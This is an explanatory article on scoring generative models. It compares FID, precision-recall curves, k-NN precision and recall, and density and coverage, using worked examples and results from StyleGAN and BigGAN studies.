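# Precision and recall, density and coverage, and Jensen-Shannon distance as scores for generative models, and where they disagree

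## What is being scored, and from what evidence

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. A model trained on photographs of faces outputs faces of people who do not exist. Others output handwritten digits, sentences or rows of a table. The training examples come from an unknown probability distribution P, the data distribution, and the model defines a second distribution Q, from which anyone with the model can draw as many samples as they want. The model is good to the extent that Q matches P. Nobody can write down P for photographs of faces, so researchers compare a set of generated samples with a set of real ones. Precision and recall, density and coverage, and the Jensen-Shannon distance each turn that comparison into numbers, and they do not always agree on which of two models is better.

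An older score is the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples outside its training set. Many models have no likelihood function. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) calls these models implicit, because they only produce samples, and calls models with a likelihood function explicit. Even when a likelihood is available, it reveals little about what the samples look like, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed. If a good model is mixed with white noise so that 99 samples in 100 are noise, the log-likelihood per image drops by at most log 100, about 4.61, because the mixture still assigns every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does. The gap between two models can be in the thousands even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture can outscore a respectable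 model despite producing almost all noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces perfect pictures but has a poor likelihood on new data.

### How a GAN learns, and what it leaves out

Much of the evidence about these scores comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a sample, and the discriminator takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to label real and generated samples more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the process ends where Q equals P. In practice, the alternation hinders this.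 Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that, for any fixed discriminator, the best generator outputs only the sample that the discriminator rates highest. Each generator step therefore partly collapses the output towards that sample. The discriminator then learns to reject it, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely without the output spreading out.

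A mode is a distinct kind of sample in the data, such as one digit class, and mode dropping means generating some modes too rarely or never. Metz and colleagues trained a standard GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. The generator moved around the ring but never put substantial probability on more than one cluster at a time. They also built a dataset with 1,000 known modes, one for every combination of three handwritten digits. The standard GAN produced 628 of these modes on average when the discriminator was half the size of the generator, and about 31 when it was a quarter of the size. Letting each generator update take account of the discriminator's next ten steps raised these counts to 817 and 327. The opposite error, mode invention, means generating kinds of sample that the real data do not contain.

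### Fidelity and diversity

Fidelity is how realistic the generated samples are, and diversity is how much of the variety in the real data they reproduce. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows a failure of fidelity, a generated animal nicknamed "Fallout Cow" that stands on two legs and on four at once. The tutorial also describes a generator with poor diversity, which produces many images of the same dog from different views. Each of those images might still pass for a photograph.

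Both terms are relative to the real data, so a crisp picture of a car has low fidelity if the model was supposed to learn faces.

People quickly notice a generated image that doesn't belong, but they are bad at noticing which kinds of image are missing. Someone who looks at fifty images cannot tell whether a model has lost 400 of 1,000 modes. Metz and colleagues also observed that dropping modes tends to make samples look better, since the model uses all its capacity on common, typical cases. Judging samples only by eye therefore favors models that drop modes, which is one of the two failures an evaluation should catch.

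### From samples to points in a feature space

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure that most measures for images share. The evaluator draws a set of real samples and a set of generated ones, typically 10,000 to 50,000 of each. A fixed neural network converts every sample into a vector, often with thousands of entries. The space of these vectors is called the feature space, and all distances from here on are distances between vectors. The evaluator uses the two sets of vectors to estimate the real and generated distributions, or only the regions they occupy, and computes a score from the estimates.

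Distances measured pixel by pixel, without a network, are sensitive to small shifts that people barely notice. Theis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They cut a 28-by-28-pixel window out of each of the 50,000 training images, then moved the window down and to the right, one pixel at a time, by up to four pixels. In their examples, a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different training image the nearest one. A measure built on such distances would treat a face and the same face slightly off-centre as very different images.

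Images are usually compared by their features in a network such as Inception-v3 or VGG-16, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes of objects. In the later layers of these networks, images with similar content have similar features. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) compared a late layer of VGG-16 with a set of earlier layers that retain more of the spatial layout. The late layer worked considerably better, presumably because even a large sample rarely contains two images with nearly the same layout. Using a different network can change the scores and sometimes the ranking of the models. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) applies the same approach to the datasets used to train language models.

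### Support, density ratio and divergence

The support of a distribution is the region where it has any probability. A finite set of samples gives only isolated points in that region, so an estimate of the support has to fill in the space between them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do this by placing a ball around each sample, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples in its set. The union of these k-NN balls is the estimate. A larger k fills more of the gaps but also extends the estimate further past the true boundary.

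The balls are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. For example, with k = 1 and five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first four points have balls of radius 1. The fifth is an outlier, a sample far from all others in its set. Its nearest neighbour is 7 away, so its ball runs from 3 to 17 and covers more of the line than the other four balls together.

The density ratio q(x)/p(x) measures how often a model generates something relative to how often it occurs in the real data, which support leaves out. Here p and q are the probability densities of the real and generated data. The ratio is 1 everywhere for a perfect model, falls to 0 at a mode the model never generates, and grows without limit at a mode that doesn't exist in the real data. A digit generator that writes the digit 4 a hundred times too rarely has the right support but a ratio of 0.01 around the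 fours. We can't read the ratio directly from two sets of samples, but a classifier can estimate it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator outputs D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so q(x)/p(x) = (1 − D(x))/D(x). If D is 0.8 at some face, the model produces such faces at a quarter of their real frequency.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence condenses such ratios into one number. For distributions over a finite list of outcomes,

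KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is also lopsided. Suppose the real data have two equally common modes and the model generates only the first. Then KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because Q gives no probability to something that happens half the time, while KL(Q‖P) is only log 2, about 0.69. If the model invents a second mode that the data lack, the two values change places. The direction matters in training as well: *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Minimising KL(P‖Q) stretches the curve over both peaks and the empty stretch between them, whereas minimising KL(Q‖P) puts it on one peak and abandons the other.

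Mode dropping in GANs seems to come from the training procedure rather than from the divergence that they approximately minimise. Goodfellow thought so because GANs built to minimise KL(P‖Q) also generate only a few modes.

### Truncation, a dial with a known direction

Testing a measure of fidelity or diversity requires models whose fidelity and diversity differ in a known direction. The truncation trick produces such models easily. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, applied it to BigGAN, their large GAN for ImageNet. During training, each entry of the generator's random input is drawn from a normal distribution. When sampling, they redrew every entry whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, which keeps the input near the centre of that distribution. As the threshold falls, individual images get better but the set as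 a whole becomes less varied.

StyleGAN, a GAN best known for generating faces, uses a variant of the truncation trick that gives smoother control. Its generator converts the random input into an intermediate vector w. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) replaces w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average of these vectors. Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, while lowering it to 0 makes every output the same, a sort of average face. For values in between, *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) found that truncation removed virtually all visible artifacts, but also turned the faces towards the camera, flattened the lighting, reduced facial hair and lightened skin.

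As ψ goes down, a sound measure of fidelity should go up and a sound measure of diversity should go down, at least roughly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used this expectation to compare measures. It gives the direction of each change but not the size, since nobody knows what the correct diversity is at ψ = 0.5. The expectation also fails for some generators. Only 16% of the models that Brock and colleagues trained without an added smoothness penalty tolerated truncation, compared with 60% of those trained with it. Some of the larger models produced saturated, damaged images instead of better ones.

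### The Fréchet Inception Distance and its blind spot

The standard score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed. It uses the last pooling layer of Inception-v3 as the feature space. The evaluator computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the generated vectors, usually from 50,000 images, and the same quantities m_w and C_w for the real ones. FID treats each cloud as a multivariate normal distribution and takes the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

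FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^{1/2}),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. When Heusel and colleagues degraded face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or a growing share of unrelated ImageNet pictures, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the earlier Inception Score wavered or even moved the wrong way. *MIND* (2026) still calls FID the de facto standard, though two very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance. The scale is also running out at the good end. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training images, and many recent generators report about 1.5 or less, although the strong ones still fall well short of real images once several other feature spaces enter the comparison.

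FID combines both failures into one score. In one dimension, it reduces to (m − m_w)² + (σ − σ_w)², where m and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation, and m_w and σ_w are those of the real data. If the means agree and σ_w = 2, a model with σ = 1, which misses the edges of the data, gets the same score of 1 as a model with σ = 3, which generates samples beyond them.

Trained models with different flaws can also get similar FIDs. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The first produces convincing images of only some of the ten digits, while the second produces poor images that seem to cover all ten. Their FIDs are 32 and 29, and a similar pair trained on faces scored 65 and 62. The paper also compares sets of real CIFAR-10 images with a reference set of five classes.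 A set missing one of those classes and a set with all five plus an extra class got similar FIDs, so the score did not distinguish a missing class from an added one.

FID also gives more weight to variety, relative to image quality, than a viewer would. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a StyleGAN setup that made high-quality faces of limited variety with another that had large variety but in which practically every image was broken. The two had almost equal FIDs. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) reports that truncation at ψ = 0.5, a setting that people choose because the faces look better, worsened StyleGAN2's FID from about 37 to about 81. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noticed that, as a result, researchers say they optimise FID but illustrate their papers with images from a truncated model, whose FID is often worse.

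CMMD, a newer score that does not assume normal distributions, has the same problem. According to *CADMA* (2026), when one model beats another on CMMD, the score does not show whether the difference comes from fidelity, diversity or both. Someone who wants to repair a model needs to know which, since the repairs differ.

Models are harder to rank with two scores than with one. FID is a single number, so it can rank any list of models or pick the best of many snapshots from a training run. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured fidelity and diversity separately, the snapshots from a single StyleGAN run covered a wide range of trade-offs, with no neutral way to choose among them. They kept the Pareto frontier, meaning the snapshots that no other snapshot beats on both measures, and did not pick a single best one.

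## Precision and recall: does each sample fall where the other set lies?

In information retrieval, precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns. Sajjadi and colleagues applied the two terms to generative models so that a model that drops modes and a model that makes bad pictures would no longer get the same score. Their precision measures how much of the generated distribution Q a part of the real distribution P could generate, and their recall measures how much of P a part of Q could generate, so swapping P and Q swaps the two values.

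### A curve of trade-offs

In simple cases, precision and recall are enough to describe how a model's output differs from the real data. If the real data have two equally common modes and the model generates only the first, precision is 1 because all its samples are realistic, and recall is 0.5 because it misses half the data. If the data have one mode and the model splits its output evenly between that mode and an invented one, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1.

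It gets harder when the model has the right modes in the wrong proportions. Suppose that the real data are split 50/50 between two modes and the model's samples are split 90/10. Does the model make too little of the second mode, which is a loss of recall, or too much of the first, which is a loss of precision? Both descriptions fit. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore kept the whole range of trade-offs between them. By their definition, Q has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ satisfies

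P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here μ is a part that the two distributions share, ν_P is what the model misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. Different choices of μ allow different pairs of α and β, and the best attainable pairs form the precision-recall curve. For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, there is no need to search for μ, because the curve consists of the points

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ,

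where λ runs from 0 to infinity and equals the ratio of precision to recall at each point.

In the 50/50 and 90/10 example, λ = 1 gives min(0.5, 0.9) + min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.6 for both precision and recall. At λ = 1.8, precision is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and recall is 1/1.8, about 0.56, so all of the model's output counts as realistic but matches only 56% of the real data. At λ = 0.2, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. The curve passes through all three points, and its highest precision and highest recall are both 1 because the two distributions have the same support.

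The highest precision on any such curve is the share of Q that lies in the support of P, and the highest recall is the share of P that lies in the support of Q. Both equal 1 at the same point on the curve only if P and Q are identical. If P and Q don't overlap, the curve is only the origin. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and Q. In the example that distance is 0.4, because the first mode has probability 0.9 under the model and 0.5 in the data.

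### Estimating the curve from samples

For images, P(x) and Q(x) are unknown, so Sajjadi and colleagues replace them with histograms. They pool the Inception features of the real and generated samples and divide the pool into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They use the fraction of all real samples that fall in each cluster as P, and the same fraction for generated samples as Q. The clusters depend on k-means's random start, so they run it several times and average the curves.

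The curves distinguished missing classes from added ones on CIFAR-10, which FID had failed to do. Leaving out classes lowered recall, and adding foreign classes lowered precision. The paper also compares a second pair of MNIST GANs, both with an FID of 49. The first produces convincing examples of some digits, and the second produces poor examples of all of them. Their curves cross at a recall of about 0.6, with the first model more precise below that and the second above it. A separate digit classifier supported this reading. Its average confidence was 96.7% on the first model's samples and 88.6% on the second's, and its predictions were spread much more evenly across the digits for the second.

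The curves can also show differences within a class. Two other GANs had collapsed to producing only the digit 1, so they would score the same on a count of classes. But one of them made tilted 1s as well as straight ones, and it had slightly higher recall.

To compare hundreds of models, Sajjadi and colleagues needed something shorter than a curve. They used the F-score,

F_b = (1 + b²)pr / (b²p + r),

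where p and r are the precision and recall at one point of the curve, and took its highest value along the curve. With b = 8, recall has much more weight than precision, and with b = 1/8 the weights are reversed. They report both values. They rejected b = 1, the harmonic mean, as a summary because it treats the two kinds of loss alike.

They computed precision and recall for seven types of GAN and for variational autoencoders (VAEs), each with 100 training settings. VAEs have a reputation for blurry but varied samples. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs, as that reputation suggests.

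The F-scores lose some of the information in the curve. In the 50/50 and 90/10 example, F_8 is 0.94 and F_1/8 is 0.99, which look nearly perfect even though the total variation distance is 0.4. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that each F-score comes from a single point on the curve. With a large b, the scores mainly reflect dropped or invented modes and are not very sensitive to wrong proportions.

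Clustering also introduces errors. In *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019) compared sets of ImageNet photographs with 80 classes each, a known share of which appeared in both sets. Twenty clusters cannot separate that many classes, so the estimated curves were far too high. Adding clusters doesn't always help. When the real set was about 60% women's faces and the other set contained only women, precision should have dropped sharply at a recall of 0.6, but k-means smoothed away the drop at every number of clusters they tried.

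They replaced the clusters with a classifier that learns to tell real samples from generated ones. α(λ) is the lowest value, over all classifiers, of λ times the share of real samples mislabelled plus the share of generated samples mislabelled. A trained classifier never quite reaches this minimum, so apart from sampling noise the estimate is too high. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, also avoided clusters, by building the trade-off from Rényi divergences, a family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The curve is still in use, and *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) calls it a popular criterion.

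### Back to supports

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues objected that the curve leaves users to decide which point to read, and that the clustering method is least accurate at the curve's ends, which are the easiest points to interpret. When a model packs many samples into a small region, k-means may give that region a cluster with no real images in it. Precision then comes out low even if every sample looks real. Using fewer clusters reduces this error but makes recall too high.

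Their answer was to estimate only the two ends, and to do it without mixing the sets. Each set gets its own k-NN balls, with radii measured within that set. If x_1, …, x_N are the real samples and y_1, …, y_M the generated ones, all as vectors in the feature space, then

precision = (1/M) × the number of y_j inside at least one real ball,

recall = (1/N) × the number of x_i inside at least one generated ball.

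Precision is the fraction of generated images that look like something in the data, and recall is the fraction of real images that the generator could have made.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set k to 3 and used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, following the custom for FID. Raising k raised both scores fairly consistently, and k = 3 kept them away from 0 and 1 in most trials across datasets and GANs. Naeem and colleagues object that no exact principle is known for choosing these settings. Computing precision and recall took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, compared with four for FID.

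The two formulas work for any data where the distance between samples reflects how different they are. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies them to generated measurements of gene activity in single cells.

### Five real points and four generated ones

Suppose the real samples are the five points on a line from the previous section, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With k = 1, the first four have balls of radius 1, and the ball around 10 runs from 3 to 17. A model generates samples at 1.5, 2.5, 6 and 7.

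| Generated sample | Real balls that contain it | Its own ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | those around 1 and 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 2.5 | those around 2 and 3 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 6 | the one around 10 | 5 to 7 |
| 7 | the one around 10 | 6 to 8 |

Every generated sample lies in at least one real ball, so precision is 4/4 = 1.0. The generated balls contain the real points 1, 2 and 3 but miss 0 and 10, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6. The samples at 6 and 7 count as realistic only because of the outlier at 10, although each is 3 units from the nearest real point.

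Precision gives each sample a yes or no. To rank individual images, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defined a realism score, which divides the radius of each real ball by the distance from its centre to the generated sample and takes the largest result. A score of 1 or more means that the sample is inside at least one ball. In the example, the sample at 7 scores 7/3, or about 2.3, which is higher than the score of 2 for the sample at 1.5. Without the outlier's ball, the sample at 7 would score 0.25. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore discard the larger half of the balls before computing realism. They keep all the balls for precision, arguing that few samples in a large set will land in the sparse regions where the balls are big.

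### The evidence from StyleGAN and BigGAN

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tested the method on data for which they knew the correct scores. They built ten clusters of points in the plane, put five of them in the real data and let an imaginary generator cover one, then two, and so on up to all ten. The method gave the correct scores every time. For instance, precision should be 1 and recall 0.8 when the generator covers four of the five real clusters, and precision should be 0.5 and recall 1 when it covers all ten. The clustering method did about as well on this test, apart from some artifacts of k-means.

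The k-NN and clustering methods gave different results on StyleGAN's faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four setups, A to D. A used heavy truncation and made excellent faces that all looked much alike, and its FID was 91.7. B made good faces of limited variety and D made varied but mostly broken ones, yet their FIDs were almost equal (16.9 and 16.7). C had the best FID (4.5), and its samples included hats, sunglasses and some distorted faces. The k-NN precision fell from A to D, with a large drop at the end, while recall rose from A to C and then held steady, which matches what a viewer sees. The clustering method's F-scores were close to perfect for B, C and D, and A had the lowest precision of the four.

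Varying the truncation setting ψ on a single StyleGAN gave the same contrast. As ψ increased from 0 to 1, k-NN precision fell and recall rose from zero, as expected. With the clustering method, both precision and recall rose.

Part of this contrast depends on what precision should mean. At ψ = 0, the model outputs only one average face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expect a precision of 1 there because that face looks real. Sykes and colleagues, like Djolonga and colleagues before them, expect 0 because a continuous distribution of faces gives any single exact image a probability of zero, so min(λP, Q) is zero and the precision-recall curve shrinks to the origin. On that view, the high k-NN precision is the mistake. Anyone who wants to know whether the pictures are good will side with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues at this extreme, but precision in their sense then no longer estimates a point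 on the curve.

Precision and recall were tested class by class on BigGAN, with about 1,300 training images in each ImageNet class. Precision was high for classes that are mostly texture or have plentiful training data, such as lemons, broccoli and dogs, and lower for trumpets, park benches and baseball players. Recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, so the model had missed much of their variety. Yet their FIDs were 46.4 and 40.2, better than the 80.3 for park benches and 100.4 for trumpets, which had clearly higher recall. A class with little variety has a small spread in the feature space, so a model can miss most of that spread without changing FID very much.

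Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also used the scores to help explain what parts of StyleGAN do. Removing a discriminator layer meant to encourage variety within a batch of images raised precision, lowered recall and worsened FID from 4.43 to 8.58. Removing a normalisation step from the generator unexpectedly improved recall and brought FID down to 4.16, a record for that set of faces. Randomly shifting the discriminator's input images raised precision, lowered recall and improved FID slightly, to 4.27. In general, though, the versions with high recall had better FIDs.

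Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that their recall score "only measures the extent" of a distribution. One of their truncation methods replaced a random share of the generator's intermediate vectors with their average, so the model produced the average face far too often. Recall still rose slightly, because thinning out the other samples made their balls larger. A mode can likewise become rare without much effect on recall, as long as a few samples of it remain.

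### Why a perfect model scores below 1

If P and Q are identical, precision and recall should both be 1. Naeem and colleagues drew two sets of samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. By these scores, about a third of a perfect model's output is unrealistic, and the model can't produce about a third of the data.

The shortfall comes from gaps between the balls. A sample from a perfect model is one more draw from P, and it falls inside the ball around x_i only if it is at least as close to x_i as the k-th nearest of the other real samples. With N real samples, the chance of this is k/N for each ball, so the new sample lies in k balls on average. But some samples lie in many balls and others in none, and precision counts only whether a sample lies in at least one.

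In the smallest case, k = 1 and there are two real points and one generated point, all from the same continuous distribution. The generated point lies outside both balls only if the two real points are the closest pair among the three. Each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the closest, so this happens a third of the time and the expected precision is 2/3. This is close to Naeem and colleagues' figures only by coincidence. With more real points, the balls overlap in ways that depend on the shape of the distribution and the number of dimensions. Whether a sample falls in one ball then affects how likely it is to fall in the others, and Naeem and colleagues conclude that the expected value has no simple expression. In their measurements, the score for a perfect match also differed considerably between normal distributions and the VGG-16 features of face photographs, so a correction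 worked out on one kind of data won't apply to another.

Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, trace the bias to fitting and testing on the same data, a familiar mistake in statistics. The balls around the real samples act as a classifier that labels points inside them real and points outside them generated. It never mislabels a real sample, but only because each real sample is the centre of its own ball. Fresh real samples would fall outside the balls as often as a perfect model's samples do. If the evaluator builds the balls from half of the samples and tests on the other half, these errors show up and the bias becomes upward instead.

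The problem also occurs outside artificial data. In 2025, Sykes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that makes images from text, to generate two sets of 40,000 landscapes with the same prompt and settings. Precision was 0.73 and recall was 0.74, although a perfect score is 1. When they compared images for the prompt "butterfly" with images for "blue butterfly", precision was 0.65 and recall was 0.21. If two sets made from the same butterfly prompt would score about as high as the landscapes did, the loss of precision is fairly small, much smaller than it looks against a perfect score, and nearly all of the difference between the "butterfly" and "blue butterfly" images is in recall.

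A precision of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the samples look wrong. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported precisions between 0.68 and 0.75 and recalls between 0.32 and 0.44 for snapshots from one StyleGAN run. They interpreted an untruncated model's recall as roughly the share of the training set that it can reproduce, but the bias makes that estimate too low by an unknown amount. One remedy is to score one half of the real data against the other half, which shows what a perfect model would get with the same features, k and number of samples. A truncated model can still exceed that precision if its samples fall in the crowded middle of the data, where the balls leave few gaps.

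A larger k also helps. Sykes and colleagues extended the k-NN scores to a full curve and measured its overlap with the true curve for two slightly shifted normal distributions, using 10,000 samples from each. The overlap was 0.43 with k = 4 and 0.91 with k = 100, the square root of the sample size.

Better estimates would expose a weakness in support-based precision and recall themselves. A normal distribution has some probability everywhere, so any two share the same support, and their true precision and recall are 1 however far apart they are. In experiments the k-NN scores fall as the distributions separate, which is what a user wants. Sykes, Simon and Rabin argue that this happens because two flaws offset each other, since the true values do not change with the distance and the k-NN scores estimate those values badly. The 2025 paper gives a more extreme example, in which the real data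 are white noise and the model produces one picture of a dog with a little noise added. The support-based precision is 1, although no sample of the noise would ever look like a dog. Sykes and colleagues conclude that evaluators should go back to the full curve.

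## Density and coverage: how many real neighbourhoods are reached?

A precision of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect model would score. Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing precision with density and recall with coverage, because a short counting argument gives a perfect model's score on each. Like precision, both use k-NN balls around the real samples only.

### Balls around real data only

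Naeem and colleagues criticise recall for building its balls around generated samples. Generative models tend to produce many unrealistic but varied samples, and the large balls around these may contain real samples that the model could never have produced. Real data usually have fewer outliers, so coverage builds its balls around real samples instead and measures the share of these balls that contain a generated sample. In Naeem and colleagues' tests, a few stray generated samples moved recall much more than coverage.

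Precision already uses real balls but gives each sample only a yes or no, which is how one outlier inflated it in the five-point example. Density records how many balls contain each sample. With N real samples and M generated ones y_1, …, y_M,

density = (1/(kM)) × the sum, over all y_j, of the number of real balls that contain y_j,

coverage = (1/N) × the number of real balls that contain at least one y_j.

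For the same five real and four generated points, with k = 1, the balls contain the following:

| Real sample | Its ball | Generated samples inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 to 17 | 6 and 7 |

The last column has six entries, so density is 6/(1 × 4) = 1.5. Four of the five balls contain at least one generated sample, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. On the same points, precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.6. Density can exceed 1 because a generated sample can lie in more than k balls, but coverage is a proportion of the balls, so it is at most 1.

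The outlier at 10 still inflates the score here because k is 1, so the samples at 6 and 7 each get a full point from its ball. With k = 5, each ball that contains a sample would add only a fifth of a point. A sample that lies only in the outlier's ball would then get 0.2, whereas precision would give it 1.

Building balls only on real data has practical advantages too. The evaluator computes them once per dataset, while recall needs new balls for every model and every snapshot of a training run. Coverage also varies less from one draw of samples to the next. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of randomness in these scores, compared 250 sets of 50,000 generated images with the same ImageNet photographs. Coverage averaged 0.224 with a standard deviation of 0.0016. Recall averaged 0.314 with a standard deviation of 0.0044, which is about twice the standard deviation that independent yes-or-no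 outcomes would give.

Recall can even rise when the generated samples thin out, as it did in one of the StyleGAN truncation tests. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, tested coverage by removing up to 80% of the generated samples in steps. Coverage fell in all 12 layers of the feature network, as it should, but the paper warns that removing samples this way can reverse the direction of k-NN precision and recall.

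### What a perfect model scores

Suppose that the real and generated samples all come independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the N real balls then contains a given generated sample with probability k/N (see the previous section), so the sample lies in k balls on average. Density divides this count by k, so its expected value is exactly 1 for any N, M and k.

For coverage, pick one real sample, x_1, and rank all M generated samples together with the N − 1 other real ones by their distance from x_1. The ball around x_1 contains no generated sample exactly when the k nearest are all real. The nearest is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1). If it is, the next one is real with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on for k steps. Multiplying these gives the chance that the ball is empty, so

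E[coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)].

If M = N and both grow, each of the k factors tends to 1/2 and the expected coverage tends to 1 − 1/2^k.

The argument uses only the ranks of distances, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of dimensions. Unlike precision, coverage averages over individual balls, so its expected value is the same however much the balls overlap.

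In the five-point example, the formula gives 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, which is the coverage a perfect model would average with so few points and k = 1. The coverage of 0.8 that looked like a small failure is above this average.

Naeem and colleagues checked the formulas on the two identical 64-dimensional normal distributions for which precision and recall were 0.68 and 0.67. Density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. The expected values also held for the 4,096-dimensional VGG-16 features of face photographs. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) compared 10,000 samples from each of two identical 32-dimensional normal distributions, with k = 5. Density was 0.959 and coverage 0.965. So density can be several per cent off its expected value in a single comparison, even with thousands of samples. A sample can lie in more balls as the number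 of dimensions grows, and a few such samples can shift the average.

Density can also hide failures because it is an average. In an example from Salvy and colleagues, with k = 2, two generated samples lie in three real balls each and a third lies in none. Density is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1, the value for a perfect model, although one of the three samples is bad.

### Choosing k

The formula for expected coverage gives a rule for choosing k, which precision and recall lack. Naeem and colleagues require a perfect model to have an expected coverage above 0.95. They set M = N = 10,000, which is large enough for the approximation 1 − 1/2^k to be accurate and small enough to compute quickly. The smallest k that meets the requirement is 5, with an expected coverage of about 0.969, compared with about 0.938 for k = 4.

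The same rule works for other data, as long as we can define a distance between samples. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) compared sets of 4,096 time series using a distance that allows for stretching along the time axis. With k = 10, the expected coverage for a perfect match was about 0.999.

The threshold of 0.95 is a convention. At k = 3 the target is 0.875, and a user who knows this can judge a model against it just as well. Using the same M for every model compared matters more. If M is twice the number of real samples, the expected coverage at k = 5 rises from 0.969 to about 0.996, because each factor in the formula is about 1/3 instead of 1/2. Expected density stays at 1.

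### Coverage when the densities differ

The counting argument extends to imperfect models. Let r be the density ratio q(x)/p(x) at a real sample x. Take equally many real and generated samples, keep k fixed and let both sets grow. If the densities are smooth, the ball around x eventually becomes so small that r hardly changes inside it. Each sample close to x is then real with probability 1/(1 + r), and the k nearest are all real with probability (1 + r)^(−k). Averaging over the real data gives

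coverage → E_P[1 − (1 + r)^(−k)],

where E_P stands for the average over P. A perfect model has r = 1 everywhere, which gives 1 − 1/2^k again. Sykes and colleagues relied on the same kind of count in 2024, when they proved that their k-NN estimate of the precision-recall curve converges. For fixed k, the number of real samples among the k nearest follows a binomial distribution with probability p/(p + q), which is 1/(1 + r).

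With k = 5, the chance that a real ball contains a generated sample is 0.05 for r = 0.01, 0.38 for r = 0.1, 0.87 for r = 0.5, 0.97 for r = 1 and 0.996 for r = 2. The curve rises steeply at first and is almost flat above r = 1. If a model generates one kind of sample twice as often as it should, coverage there rises by less than 0.03, but the model generates too few samples elsewhere, and coverage there falls by more. Because the curve is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that an uneven spread can only lower the average. The maximum coverage for large independent samples is therefore 0.969, and only a model with r = 1 throughout the real data reaches it. A program that outputs each training image once would exceed this maximum, with a coverage of 1, because every copy lies in the ball of its original.

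The earlier example of a 50/50 split in the data and a 90/10 split in the model's samples shows what this means for k. There r is 1.8 in one mode and 0.2 in the other. The formula gives these large-sample values:

| k | Perfect model | 90/10 split | First mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.796 | 0.498 |
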